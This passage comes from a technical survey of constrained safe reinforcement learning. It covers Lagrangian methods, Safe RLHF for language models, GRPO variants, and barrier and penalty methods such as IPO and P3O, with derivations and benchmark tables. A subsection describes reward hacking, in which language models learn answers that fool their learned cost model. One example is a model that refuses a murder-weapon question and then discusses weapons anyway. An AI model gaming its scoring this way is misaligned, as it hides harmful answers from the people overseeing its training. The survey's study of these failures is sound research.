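This argument has a gap, because disagreement only reveals errors that the critics don't share. They all learn from the same buffer and for the same actor, so their estimates can be similar and all too low. This probably matters most where unsafe events are rare. On PointButton2, a button-pressing task with many hazards, the cautious estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to sparse costs.

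The ablations are fairly convincing. With $k = 0$, violations rose considerably, and on two button tasks the final policy never met the limit. With $\beta = 0$, both reward and cost oscillated severely. Over six seeds per task, CAL beat a PID version of SAC-Lagrangian and WCSAC early in training. It also matched the return of the best on-policy methods in far fewer steps.

CAL usually makes 20 updates per environment step, many more than the other off-policy methods make by default, and this could have explained its speed. Wu and colleagues tested this on two tasks by giving the other methods more updates. Those methods' returns improved but their safety did not, as expected if extra training does not remove a cost critic's bias.

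They also tried CAL on a live advertising platform, where an automatic bidder tries to maximise advertisers' payments while keeping each advertiser's return on investment above a target. The bidder could change only once a week, so it had to learn from stored data. The platform collected 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. In the last week, CAL brought in payments of 226 (in normalised units), while the best of the four other methods reached 96. CAL missed the target 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% for that method, so neither reliably enforced the constraint.

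### SAC-ALaM: a price for every state

A single multiplier gives risk the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes an agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough near hazards. They limit the expected future cost $F(s)$ from each state $s$ and train a network $\lambda(s)$ to give each state its own multiplier.

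Earlier methods used gradient ascent to train a network that outputs a multiplier for each state, which tends to oscillate even more than a single multiplier. When an update raises the multiplier in one state, the network generalises and also raises it in similar states, including safe ones. Later updates can then overwrite multipliers that were correct.

SAC-ALaM, their algorithm, computes the price that each sampled state should have and fits the network to it by regression. With $g(s) = F(s) - d$, the target is

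$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho\,g(s)\big).$$

If the current multiplier is 2 and $\rho = 5$, a state that exceeds its limit by 0.2 gets a target of 3. The multiplier network takes five small steps towards such targets after every 200 policy updates. The actor's objective also includes a quadratic penalty of strength $\rho$, and $\rho$ grows by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5. The method uses the larger of two cost critics' estimates to avoid underestimating cost, whereas SAC uses the smaller of two estimates for reward.

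The theory requires $F(s) \le 0$, meaning no future unsafe steps. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to $d = 0.1$ to keep the agent from becoming too cautious. This also allows the multipliers to fall. Cost is never negative, so with $d = 0$ and a correct critic, a state's multiplier could only rise or stay the same. With $d = 0.1$ and $\rho = 5$, the multiplier of a completely safe state can fall by 0.5 per round. The relaxed limit is still strict, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ it corresponds to about one unsafe step in 1,000.

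Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit point of the policies is optimal. The proof assumes that return is concave and future cost convex in the policy, which is generally false for neural networks. Paternain and colleagues described each policy by how often it visits each state, which avoided such an assumption, but Zhang and colleagues explain that this approach is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints.

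The experiments therefore matter more than the proof. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps each, SAC-ALaM had the best combination of normalised return and cost. SAC-Lagrangian and an earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly, while PID control and a single-multiplier augmented Lagrangian were steadier but often achieved lower returns. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent led to more oscillation, so the regression helps. Taking the larger of two cost critics' estimates was not tested separately, so it is hard to say how much of the safety comes from reducing the bias.

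Maps of the learned Lagrange multipliers also look sensible. As the robot moves faster, the multiplier rises around an obstacle, where the robot would need more room to brake. The earlier network's multipliers became almost uniformly high when the robot moved fast.

### SGPC: pulling actions towards safer ones nearby

In ordinary SAC-Lagrangian, $\lambda$ falls once the policy is safe, and the reward term can then push the policy back over the limit. Liu and colleagues propose a safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC), which adds a second safety multiplier that does not fall. It works as follows:

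1. For each state in a training batch, the current policy proposes an action $a$.
2. If the predicted cost is above the limit, the method tries random small changes $\Delta a$, 15 for locomotion and 63 for navigation, and also considers leaving the action as it is.
3. It picks the option with the lowest sum of remaining violation and $0.1\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1$, so a change has to reduce the violation by more than a tenth of its size.
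4. The actor's loss includes a term that pulls the policy towards $a + \Delta a$, with a weight $\mu$.
5. The multiplier $\mu$ grows whenever the search has found a safer action, and otherwise stays the same.

The altered action serves only as a training target, and the agent never executes it. Half of the actor's loss is still the ordinary SAC-Lagrangian loss.

SGPC also addresses the critic's bias by adding the difference between the recent measured cost and the critic's average prediction to every prediction in the search. If the critic predicts 1.5 on average and the measured cost is 2.5, the search adds 1 to each prediction. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic because the measured cost and the average prediction cover different states. The update of $\lambda$ still uses the uncorrected critic, and it evaluates the safer action $a + \Delta a$ instead of the action the agent would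 take. Both choices can make $\lambda$ too low, so $\mu$ has to provide much of the safety.

The table gives the mean return and cost at a limit of 25, over 100 test episodes for each of five seeds:

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return / cost | SAC with PID: return / cost | SAC with SGPC: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 1,618 / 27.9 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,521 / 3.0 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
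| Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,128 / 34.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 1,608 / 17.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 5,697 / 8.9 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 26.2 / 26.5 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 34.8 / 23.1 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 33.2 / 22.0 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

SAC-Lagrangian exceeds the cost limit on four of the eight tasks, while SGPC stays well below it on all eight. On Ant and Walker2d, SGPC also earns two to three times SAC-Lagrangian's return. On CarGoal1 and PointButton1, SGPC incurs little more than half the allowed cost and earns less than SAC-Lagrangian. This may be because SGPC's multiplier can rise but never fall, so early violations can leave the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

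Liu and colleagues describe SGPC as fairly insensitive to its settings, but their results cast doubt on this. On Hopper, the mean cost was 4.0 with 16 options per search, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. On PointGoal1, the default of 64 gave a return of 25.6 with a standard deviation of 1.4, whereas 16, 256 and 1,024 all gave about 20 with a standard deviation of about 10. Those results would occur if four seeds scored about 25 and the fifth learned nothing. SAC-Lagrangian's return on the same task, 20.6 with a standard deviation of 10.3, also fits this pattern, so SGPC's higher return there may be due to a single seed.

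Neither SGPC's experiments nor SAC-ALaM's include CAL, the method designed most directly to correct the cost critic's bias. It is therefore unclear whether using a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state or steering the policy towards safer actions helps much once the cost estimates are conservative enough.

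## Safe RLHF: PPO-Lagrangian for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model into a chat assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and PPO fine-tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, each token (a word or part of one) is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and one answer is an episode.

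Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, but a single reward has to cover both. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) kept helpfulness as the reward and made harmfulness a cost with a limit, so that PPO-Lagrangian could balance the two. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of human safety judgements, had already tried PPO-Lagrangian on the same base model.

### Separate labels for help and harm

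If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan follows the instruction better than a refusal but is more harmful. Annotators who have to pick one overall winner will weigh these two qualities differently. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

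Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. When the researchers spot-checked the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and less than 80% of the overall ones. Separate labels also led to better models. PPO with a single preference made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) later found a similar advantage for separate labels on a new dataset. Even with separate labels, crowdworkers disagreed on about one comparison in three, so both scoring models learn from noisy data.

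### The cost model and its zero point

The reward model is an ordinary preference model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises $-\log\sigma(R(y_w) - R(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so no particular score marks the boundary between good and bad. A cost limit needs such a boundary. The cost model's loss therefore has a second part:

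$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(C(y_h) - C(y_s))\big] - \mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(s_h C(y_h)) + \log\sigma(s_s C(y_s))\big].$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer, $y_s$ is the less harmful one, and each $s$ is $+1$ if crowdworkers marked that answer unsafe and $-1$ if they marked it safe. The first part ranks the two answers by cost, and the second pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Roughly, $\sigma(C)$ is the predicted probability that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, so a cost of 2 corresponds to 88% and a cost of $-3$ to about 5%.

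Without the second part, the model's scores matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, little better than guessing. With it, the first-round model matched 95.6%, and its accuracy in ranking pairs rose from 69.5% to 74.5%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning has no simple way to enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and $-3$ in the second and third. (They write the limit as $-d$.) The limit bounds an average of positive and negative scores. Very different mixtures of answers can have the same average, so a limit of $-3$ doesn't set a rate of harmful answers. In Safety Gym, by contrast, each step has a cost of 0 or 1, so the average cost is the expected number of unsafe steps.

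### Updating the multiplier

Fine-tuning uses the PPO-Lagrangian update, including the division by $1+\lambda$. The reward and cost models score only the finished answer. A moving average of the cost determines how $\lambda$ changes. Safe RLHF also adds a penalty on every token to keep the model close to a frozen copy of itself from the start of the round.

This penalty lowers the reward and raises the cost by the same amount, $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio. After the division by $1+\lambda$, its total weight is $\beta$ for any $\lambda$, so a large multiplier alone can't make the penalty negligible. In the 2023 preprint, Dai and colleagues used $\beta/2$ for both the reward and the cost, which halves the total weight.

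The multiplier update differs from the versions in SafePO and OmniSafe:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(J_c - d).$$

This is gradient ascent on $\ln\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive without clamping. Each update changes $\lambda$ by roughly $\alpha\lambda^2(J_c - d)$, so $\lambda$ changes slowly when it is small. With the first round's learning rate of 0.01 and a cost 2 above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 4 by 0.33 but a multiplier of 0.1 by only 0.0002. If a long safe period drives $\lambda$ close to zero, the penalty will take a long time to recover after a new violation.

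### Three rounds of training

The base model was Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Dai and colleagues trained it for three rounds and called the results Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they collected answers from the latest model, had 70 crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained fine-tuning. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also looked for prompts that made the model misbehave (red-teaming) and added them to the training set.

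The crowdworkers labelled about 95,000 pairs of answers in total. Both answers were unsafe in 44% of pairs in the first round and 6% in the third. Annotation cost around $70,000 and training equipment about $120,000.

On the test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Human evaluators and GPT-4 also compared answers from different models, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system chess uses:

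| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Human evaluators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 | +245 |
| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 means winning about 80%.

These are large gains on both measures, which matters because a model can easily become harmless by refusing everything. But they can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also added new labels, new scoring models and, from the second round on, prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the previous model. The test set covered the same 14 harm categories and included a tenth of the red-teaming prompts, so the 2.45% rate applies to kinds of attack that the developers already knew about.

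The comparison with a fixed weighting better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca's.

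This is somewhat surprising, because in theory the right fixed weight should do about as well as a learned one. They tested no weights between 2 and 5, so they may have missed the right one. It's also possible that the weight needs to change because training stops long before the policy has converged.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, offers some evidence for the second explanation. In one run, a learned multiplier peaked at 2 and ended at 1.42, and 7.6% of the final model's answers to adversarial prompts were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, but one of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as no penalty. These are single runs, and results varied a lot between seeds. With a different scoring model, a fixed weight of 2 did clearly worse than a learned multiplier, so a weight that works well with one scoring model may not work well with another.

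### Constrained fine-tuning since 2025

Safe RLHF is several model generations old, but researchers still build on it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a released Beaver cost model to measure harm, though only to train a model with 70 million parameters. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text.

Other projects drop parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method keeps the language model's weights frozen and trades off reward against cost during text generation.

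The base algorithm has changed too. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that needs no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Skipping the critic saves a lot of computation, but dividing by the standard deviation interferes with the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the reward for answering a harmful prompt is one minus the answer's harm score, and two answers have harm scores of 0.2 and 0.6. Without a penalty, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, and their advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalised rewards are 0 and $-2$, but the multiplier cancels out in the division, so the advantages are still $+1$ and $-1$.

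When reward and cost measure different things, standardising the combined score distorts the multiplier rather than removing it. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show that this standardisation changes the effective weight on each part, depending on how much the scores vary within the group. They instead standardise reward and cost separately and apply $\lambda$ afterwards, but concede that this no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly.

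They tested it on school mathematics problems, with short answers as the reward and correctness as one of the constraints. The share of correct answers was:

| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combined score standardised | GRPO, standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Separate standardisation clearly helps GRPO, but the evidence that GRPO is better than PPO-Lagrangian is weaker. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly ahead on the largest model. In a driving benchmark with two stages, it scored 0.536 to GRPO's 0.516 on the harder stage but did worse on the easier one. Neither experiment involved harmful text. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separate standardisation to train robot-control models, and *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives another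 Lagrangian version of GRPO from game theory.

Han did test harmful requests, using a small vision-language model with limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of legitimate requests. An off-the-shelf model scored the answers. It ranked them well but overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so meeting the refusal limit would have required a true rate of $-6\%$, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept climbing and pushed the vision-language model to refuse less, although it was refusing only about 2% of legitimate requests. Han corrected the scores with a mapping fitted to about 200 labelled answers for each question put to the scorer.

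Averaged over three seeds, the rate of harmful answers to adversarial prompts fell from 8.9% with standard GRPO to 7.6% with the uncorrected limits and 4.8% with the corrected ones. Correcting the scores therefore reduced harmful answers more than adding the constraint did. When Han standardised the combined score, the rate was 10.2% even with corrected scores, so the constraint had no benefit.

However, refusals of legitimate requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, on a test with only 100 such requests. Instructing the model to decline harmful requests, with no training, reduced harmful answers to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the legitimate requests.

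### Safe answers can offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) criticizes constraining the average cost because safe answers can offset harmful ones, a problem it calls safety compensation. For example, if a model gives one answer with a cost of $-10$ and another with a cost of 5, the average is $-2.5$, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

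The two-speed example shows the effect. Suppose a cost model gives "fast" a cost of 1 and "slow" a cost of $-1$, with a limit of 0. The agent may then choose "fast" up to half the time. If "slow" becomes safer, with a cost of $-3$, the agent may choose "fast" up to three-quarters of the time, even though "fast" is as dangerous as before.

Their method, RePO, counts only the harmful part, $\max(0, C)$, so safe answers can't offset harmful ones. When the cost model scores an answer as safe, RePO trains for helpfulness alone. Otherwise it also applies the penalty. In one experiment, they started from a model that met the average limit even though the cost model scored nearly half its answers as unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

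One option is to set a stricter limit, as Dai and colleagues did in the later rounds. Beaver-v3's 2.45% rate of harmful answers suggests that this can work well, but a stricter limit guarantees nothing about individual answers. Another option is to use costs between 0 and 1, as Girgis and colleagues and Han do. The limit then applies to the rate of harmful answers, and a very safe answer can't have a negative cost. Safe answers on some topics can still make up for harmful answers on others. For example, a 2% limit allows 40% harmful answers on a topic that makes up 5% of prompts, if all answers on other topics are harmless.

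*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the safety limit. This addresses the risk that the average looked acceptable by chance, but it doesn't prevent very safe responses from offsetting harmful ones in that average.

The objection seems right for Safe RLHF's signed costs. But RePO has its own drawback: its penalised cost is never negative, so gradient ascent can only raise $\lambda$. Since any cost model will flag some harmless answers, longer training could make a model refuse too much, although Peng and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness.

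### The model may learn to fool its cost model

With enough training, language models are known to exploit reward models by finding answers that score well without being good. A learned cost model can be exploited in the same way, and the consequences may be worse. As with SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic, underestimated costs both hide harmful answers and lower the multiplier.

Dai and colleagues warn that prolonged training against the same reward and cost models easily leads to reward hacking, and they used human evaluation on a small test set to pick a version from before that point. Some of Beaver-v1's failures still look like mild reward hacking. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the model declined to answer and then discussed suitable weapons anyway. The cost model may have learned to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, although Dai and colleagues describe such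 answers as an intermediate stage of learning.

Safe RLHF has two defences besides early stopping. The penalty for moving away from the frozen copy limits how far the model can drift towards answers that exploit scoring errors, and each round trains a new cost model on the latest model's answers. Beaver-v3 refused the murder-weapon question without giving advice. Human judges also found a low rate of harmful answers, so the improvement was not limited to the cost model's scores.

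However, retraining doesn't make the cost model reliable. Its accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two, perhaps because the remaining harmful answers were harder to recognise. In Han's experiment, the corrected scores stayed within 3 percentage points of the labelled rates from step 20 to the end of a run. This is encouraging, but the run lasted only 80 steps. Han's results also show that a constraint can fail even when nothing exploits the cost model, because the model's scores are wrong on average. Regularly comparing the scores with fresh human labels would help to catch both problems.

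## IPO and P3O: barriers and penalties in the objective

Much of the oscillation in PPO-Lagrangian comes from the multiplier's delay in responding to the cost. Changed-objective methods avoid this delay by replacing the multiplier with a function of the cost, which they add to the objective that PPO maximises. The function's slope at the policy's current cost determines how strongly the objective penalises cost. The methods differ mainly in the function's shape.

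### A fixed penalty

The simplest penalty is linear, so PPO maximises $J_r - wJ_c$ for a weight $w$ that the designer sets. A well-chosen weight can be enough to satisfy the constraints. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a properly selected fixed penalty kept a simulated four-legged robot within its constraints throughout learning.

Finding that weight is the hard part, as the fixed fine in the two-speed example showed. A linear penalty has the same slope at every cost, and the limit $d$ doesn't appear in the objective, so the designer has to search for a new weight whenever the limit changes.

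Robotics usually requires tuning many weights at once. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh et al., 2023) reports that controllers for legged robots are often trained with ten or more reward terms, some of which are penalties that protect the hardware or shape the gait. Tuning their weights often takes several months.

### IPO: a barrier just inside the limit

Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) uses a curve that gets steeper as the cost approaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, borrowed the logarithmic barrier from classical optimization and let PPO maximise

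$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) + \frac{\log\big(d - J_c(\pi_\theta)\big)}{t},$$

where the designer chooses $t > 0$. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as $J_c$ approaches $d$. The price on cost is the slope of the barrier,

$$\frac{1}{t\,(d - J_c)}.$$

With $t = 20$ and a limit of 25, the barrier weights the cost gradient by 0.05 when the cost is 24 and by 5 when it is 24.99.

In the two-speed example, the policy stops changing when the barrier's effective multiplier equals the optimal multiplier, 0.6. At $t = 20$ this happens when $0.2 - p = 1/12$, so $p$ is about 0.117 and the return is 0.47, which is 0.05 below the optimum. The policy always stops below the cost limit, because the effective multiplier reaches 0.6 before the cost reaches the limit.

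Liu and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most $m/t$ for $m$ constraints, and the example loses exactly $1/t$. In their proof, for one constraint, the gradient at the barrier's optimum is the same as that of a Lagrangian with multiplier $\lambda = 1/(t(d - J_c))$. The value of this Lagrangian is the policy's return plus $\lambda(d - J_c) = 1/t$. If the policy also maximises the Lagrangian, that value is the dual function $D(\lambda)$, which is never below the best feasible return. The best feasible return is therefore at most $1/t$ higher than the policy's. However, a zero gradient guarantees a maximum only for concave problems, so for neural networks the bound is only a guide.

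A larger $t$ shrinks the loss but makes training harder. Liu and colleagues found that it led to higher reward and higher cost, but also to slower convergence. The two-speed example suggests why. Near the solution, the barrier's weight on cost changes by $0.36t$ per unit of $p$, so when $t$ is large, a small change in the policy changes the weight a lot. With plain gradient steps at a rate of 0.1, the policy settles smoothly when $t = 20$, but when $t$ is above about 56, each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects.

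Reward and cost both rise with $t$, so Liu and colleagues find a suitable value by binary search, training once for each value they try. A designer could search for a fixed weight $w$ in the same way, but with $t$ they could keep the same value for a task when the limit changed.

### Starting outside the barrier

The logarithm is defined only when a policy's cost is below the limit, and the starting policy may not meet that condition. If the two-speed policy starts at $p = 0.5$, then $d - J_c = -0.3$ and IPO's objective is undefined. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) applied a barrier to PPO's limit on KL divergence, where this problem does not arise because each update starts at the old policy, whose divergence from itself is zero.

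The problem affects IPO's own experiments. In Point-Gather, an agent collects apples and should avoid bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. An untrained agent hits about 0.8 per episode, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how IPO brings this below the limit.

OmniSafe's code computes the penalty coefficient directly as $\kappa/(d - J_c)$ instead of using the logarithm. Here $J_c$ is the average cost of the latest episodes and $\kappa$ corresponds to $1/t$. The code then combines the reward and cost advantages as PPO-Lagrangian does. If the cost is over the limit, or the coefficient would exceed a set maximum, the code uses that maximum. An infeasible policy therefore trains with a fixed coefficient until it is feasible. This works only if the maximum is high enough. In the two-speed example, a maximum of 0.5 would never bring the policy back under the limit.

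Kim and colleagues instead set temporary limits based on the current policy's performance, so that the barrier is defined and steep enough to push the policy towards the real limit. Suppose the two-speed policy is at $p = 0.5$ and $t = 20$. A temporary limit of 0.55 gives the barrier a slope of 1, so $p$ falls and the limit can then be lowered. With a limit of 0.6, the slope is only 0.5 and $p$ rises.

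Six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot learned to cross difficult terrain with this method. Training used more than ten constraints but only three reward terms, and only one reward coefficient needed adjusting. The robots learned in simulation, where violations do no damage, so the constraints served mainly to specify the desired behaviour. Constraints are convenient for this because a joint's angle limit, for example, has a physical meaning and can be read from the robot's description file.

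### How well IPO keeps the limit

Liu and colleagues compared IPO with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and with PDO, a Lagrangian method that used the same clipped PPO objective. They ran ten random seeds on each of three tasks: Point-Gather, Point-Circle (running around a circle without leaving a safe region) and HalfCheetah with a speed limit. IPO ended with higher reward and lower cost than CPO on all three, although CPO learned faster. PDO matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather and did worst on Point-Circle. On HalfCheetah it stayed within the limit but had the lowest reward.

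*IPO: Interior-point Policy Optimization under Constraints* attributes PDO's result on Point-Circle to a bad initial multiplier and learning rate. This supports the paper's claim that IPO is easier to tune, but it is little evidence of how IPO compares with a well-tuned Lagrangian method. IPO also handled two limits at once, on bombs and on a second kind of hazard, by adding a logarithmic term to the objective for each.

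In a further test, they relaxed the Point-Gather limit to 1 bomb, which an untrained agent already meets. CPO's cost rose to about 1, while IPO's fell to about 0.25, and both earned nearly as much as their unconstrained versions. Collecting bombs earns no reward in this task, so even a tiny penalty is enough to discourage it. The barrier still penalizes cost below the limit, which clearly helps here but reduces the return where reward and cost conflict, as in the two-speed example.

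Later results for IPO are less favourable. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, OmniSafe's implementation of IPO finished 2% to 39% above the limit of 25 on eight of nine tasks. On Hopper, its reward was also low, at 186 compared with 1,692 for CSPO.

A barrier method should end below the limit, so the practical version must be losing the barrier's main property. The barrier probably takes effect too close to the limit. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, for instance, the barrier's slope is 0.01 at a cost of 24 and reaches 1 only at 24.99. The average cost varies between batches by much more than this difference, so the slope would jump between almost zero and its maximum.

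### P3O: a constant price above the limit

Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) charges nothing for cost within the limit and a constant price $\kappa$ for each unit above it. It aims to maximise

$$J_r - \kappa\max(0,\ J_c - d).$$

This is defined for every policy, so training can start from an infeasible one. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate both parts from data of the old policy, with clipping. If $\bar\rho$ is the probability ratio $\rho$ clipped to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, P3O minimises

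$$-\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\min(\rho A_r,\ \bar\rho A_r)\big] + \kappa\max\Big(0,\ \hat{\mathbb E}\big[\max(\rho A_c,\ \bar\rho A_c)\big] + (1-\gamma)\big(J_c(\pi_{\text{old}}) - d\big)\Big).$$

The first term is PPO's usual objective with its sign reversed. The cost estimate takes a maximum where the reward estimate takes a minimum, so both are pessimistic. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a costly action less likely lowers the estimated cost only until the ratio reaches 0.8. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts the excess cost to the per-step scale of the advantages, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an excess of 10 counts as 0.1.

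### When a finite penalty is exact

Zhang and colleagues prove that P3O's penalty is exact: if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Their theorem concerns a single policy update, before the approximations. The same argument works for the whole problem. For any policy,

$$J_r - \kappa\max(0, J_c - d)\ \le\ J_r - \lambda^*\max(0, J_c - d)\ \le\ J_r - \lambda^*(J_c - d)\ \le\ D(\lambda^*).$$

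The first step uses $\kappa \ge \lambda^*$. The second holds because $\max(0, x)$ is at least $x$, and the third because $D(\lambda^*)$ is the largest value the Lagrangian can take. When the duality gap is zero, $D(\lambda^*)$ equals the best feasible return. So no policy can score higher than the best feasible policy, whose penalty is zero.

In the two-speed example, P3O's objective above the limit is $0.4 + 0.6p - \kappa(p - 0.2)$. At $\kappa = 0.5$ this still rises with $p$, so the policy goes to $p = 1$, which is five times the limit. At $\kappa = 1$ it falls with $p$, so the best policy is $p = 0.2$, the constrained optimum. Any larger $\kappa$ gives the same solution.

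At $\kappa = 0.6$, every policy from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 1$ scores 0.52. The theorem as Zhang and colleagues state it covers this case, but the example shows that $\kappa$ has to be strictly greater than $\lambda^*$ to rule out infeasible solutions. A duality gap raises the threshold further. If the agent could use only deterministic policies, $\kappa$ would have to be above 0.75 for "slow" to score better than "fast".

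P3O's penalty has slope $\kappa$ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, so it doesn't support Ding and colleagues' objection that penalty methods such as P3O need very large or even infinite penalty factors. The objection is true of a quadratic penalty, because its slope is zero at the limit.

### Choosing κ

The theorem doesn't tell the designer what $\lambda^*$ is. A very large $\kappa$ would be a safe choice if the estimates were perfect, but any error in the estimated cost is multiplied by $\kappa$. Zhang and colleagues bound the error that comes from using the states visited by the old policy. For one constraint, the bound is

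$$(1+\kappa)\,\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the KL divergence between the policies and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average advantage in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is $28\varepsilon$ for $\kappa = 1$ and $294\varepsilon$ for $\kappa = 20$. These bounds are too loose to guarantee much, but they show how the risk grows.

Large penalties also cause overshooting. Suppose the two-speed agent takes plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, without PPO's clipping. Below the limit, $p$ rises by 0.06 per step. At $\kappa = 1$, it falls by 0.04 per step above the limit, so it ends up oscillating between about 0.18 and 0.26. At $\kappa = 20$, a single step from above the limit takes $p$ to 0. It then rises through 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18 to 0.24 before falling back to 0. The average return over this cycle is 0.472, about the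 same as IPO's at $t = 20$.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first multiplies $\kappa$ by a factor greater than 1 at every gradient step within an update, up to a maximum, and stops the update when the policy leaves the trust region. The second, which they used in their experiments, keeps $\kappa$ at 20 and rescales the advantages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the two-speed example, this raises the threshold from 0.6 to 1, as Stooke and colleagues' rescaling of gradients did.

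A value of 20 looks more than large enough by this standard. It is well above the largest of the best fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues found with rescaled gradients, and nearly 300 times the smallest.

Rescaling can also make the penalty switch on at the wrong point. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation changes the estimated cost, so the excess $J_c - d$ must be adjusted to match. The normalised P3O in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) includes this adjustment, but still has a separate tunable $\kappa$ for each constraint.

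OmniSafe's P3O uses a constant $\kappa$, doesn't clip the cost estimate, and adds the full excess per episode without the factor $1-\gamma$. An excess of 5 is then usually much larger than the per-step estimate of how the update changes the cost, so the penalty mostly stays on or off for a whole update, depending on the latest measured cost. Results for "P3O" from this library may therefore differ from those of the published algorithm.

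### P3O's experiments

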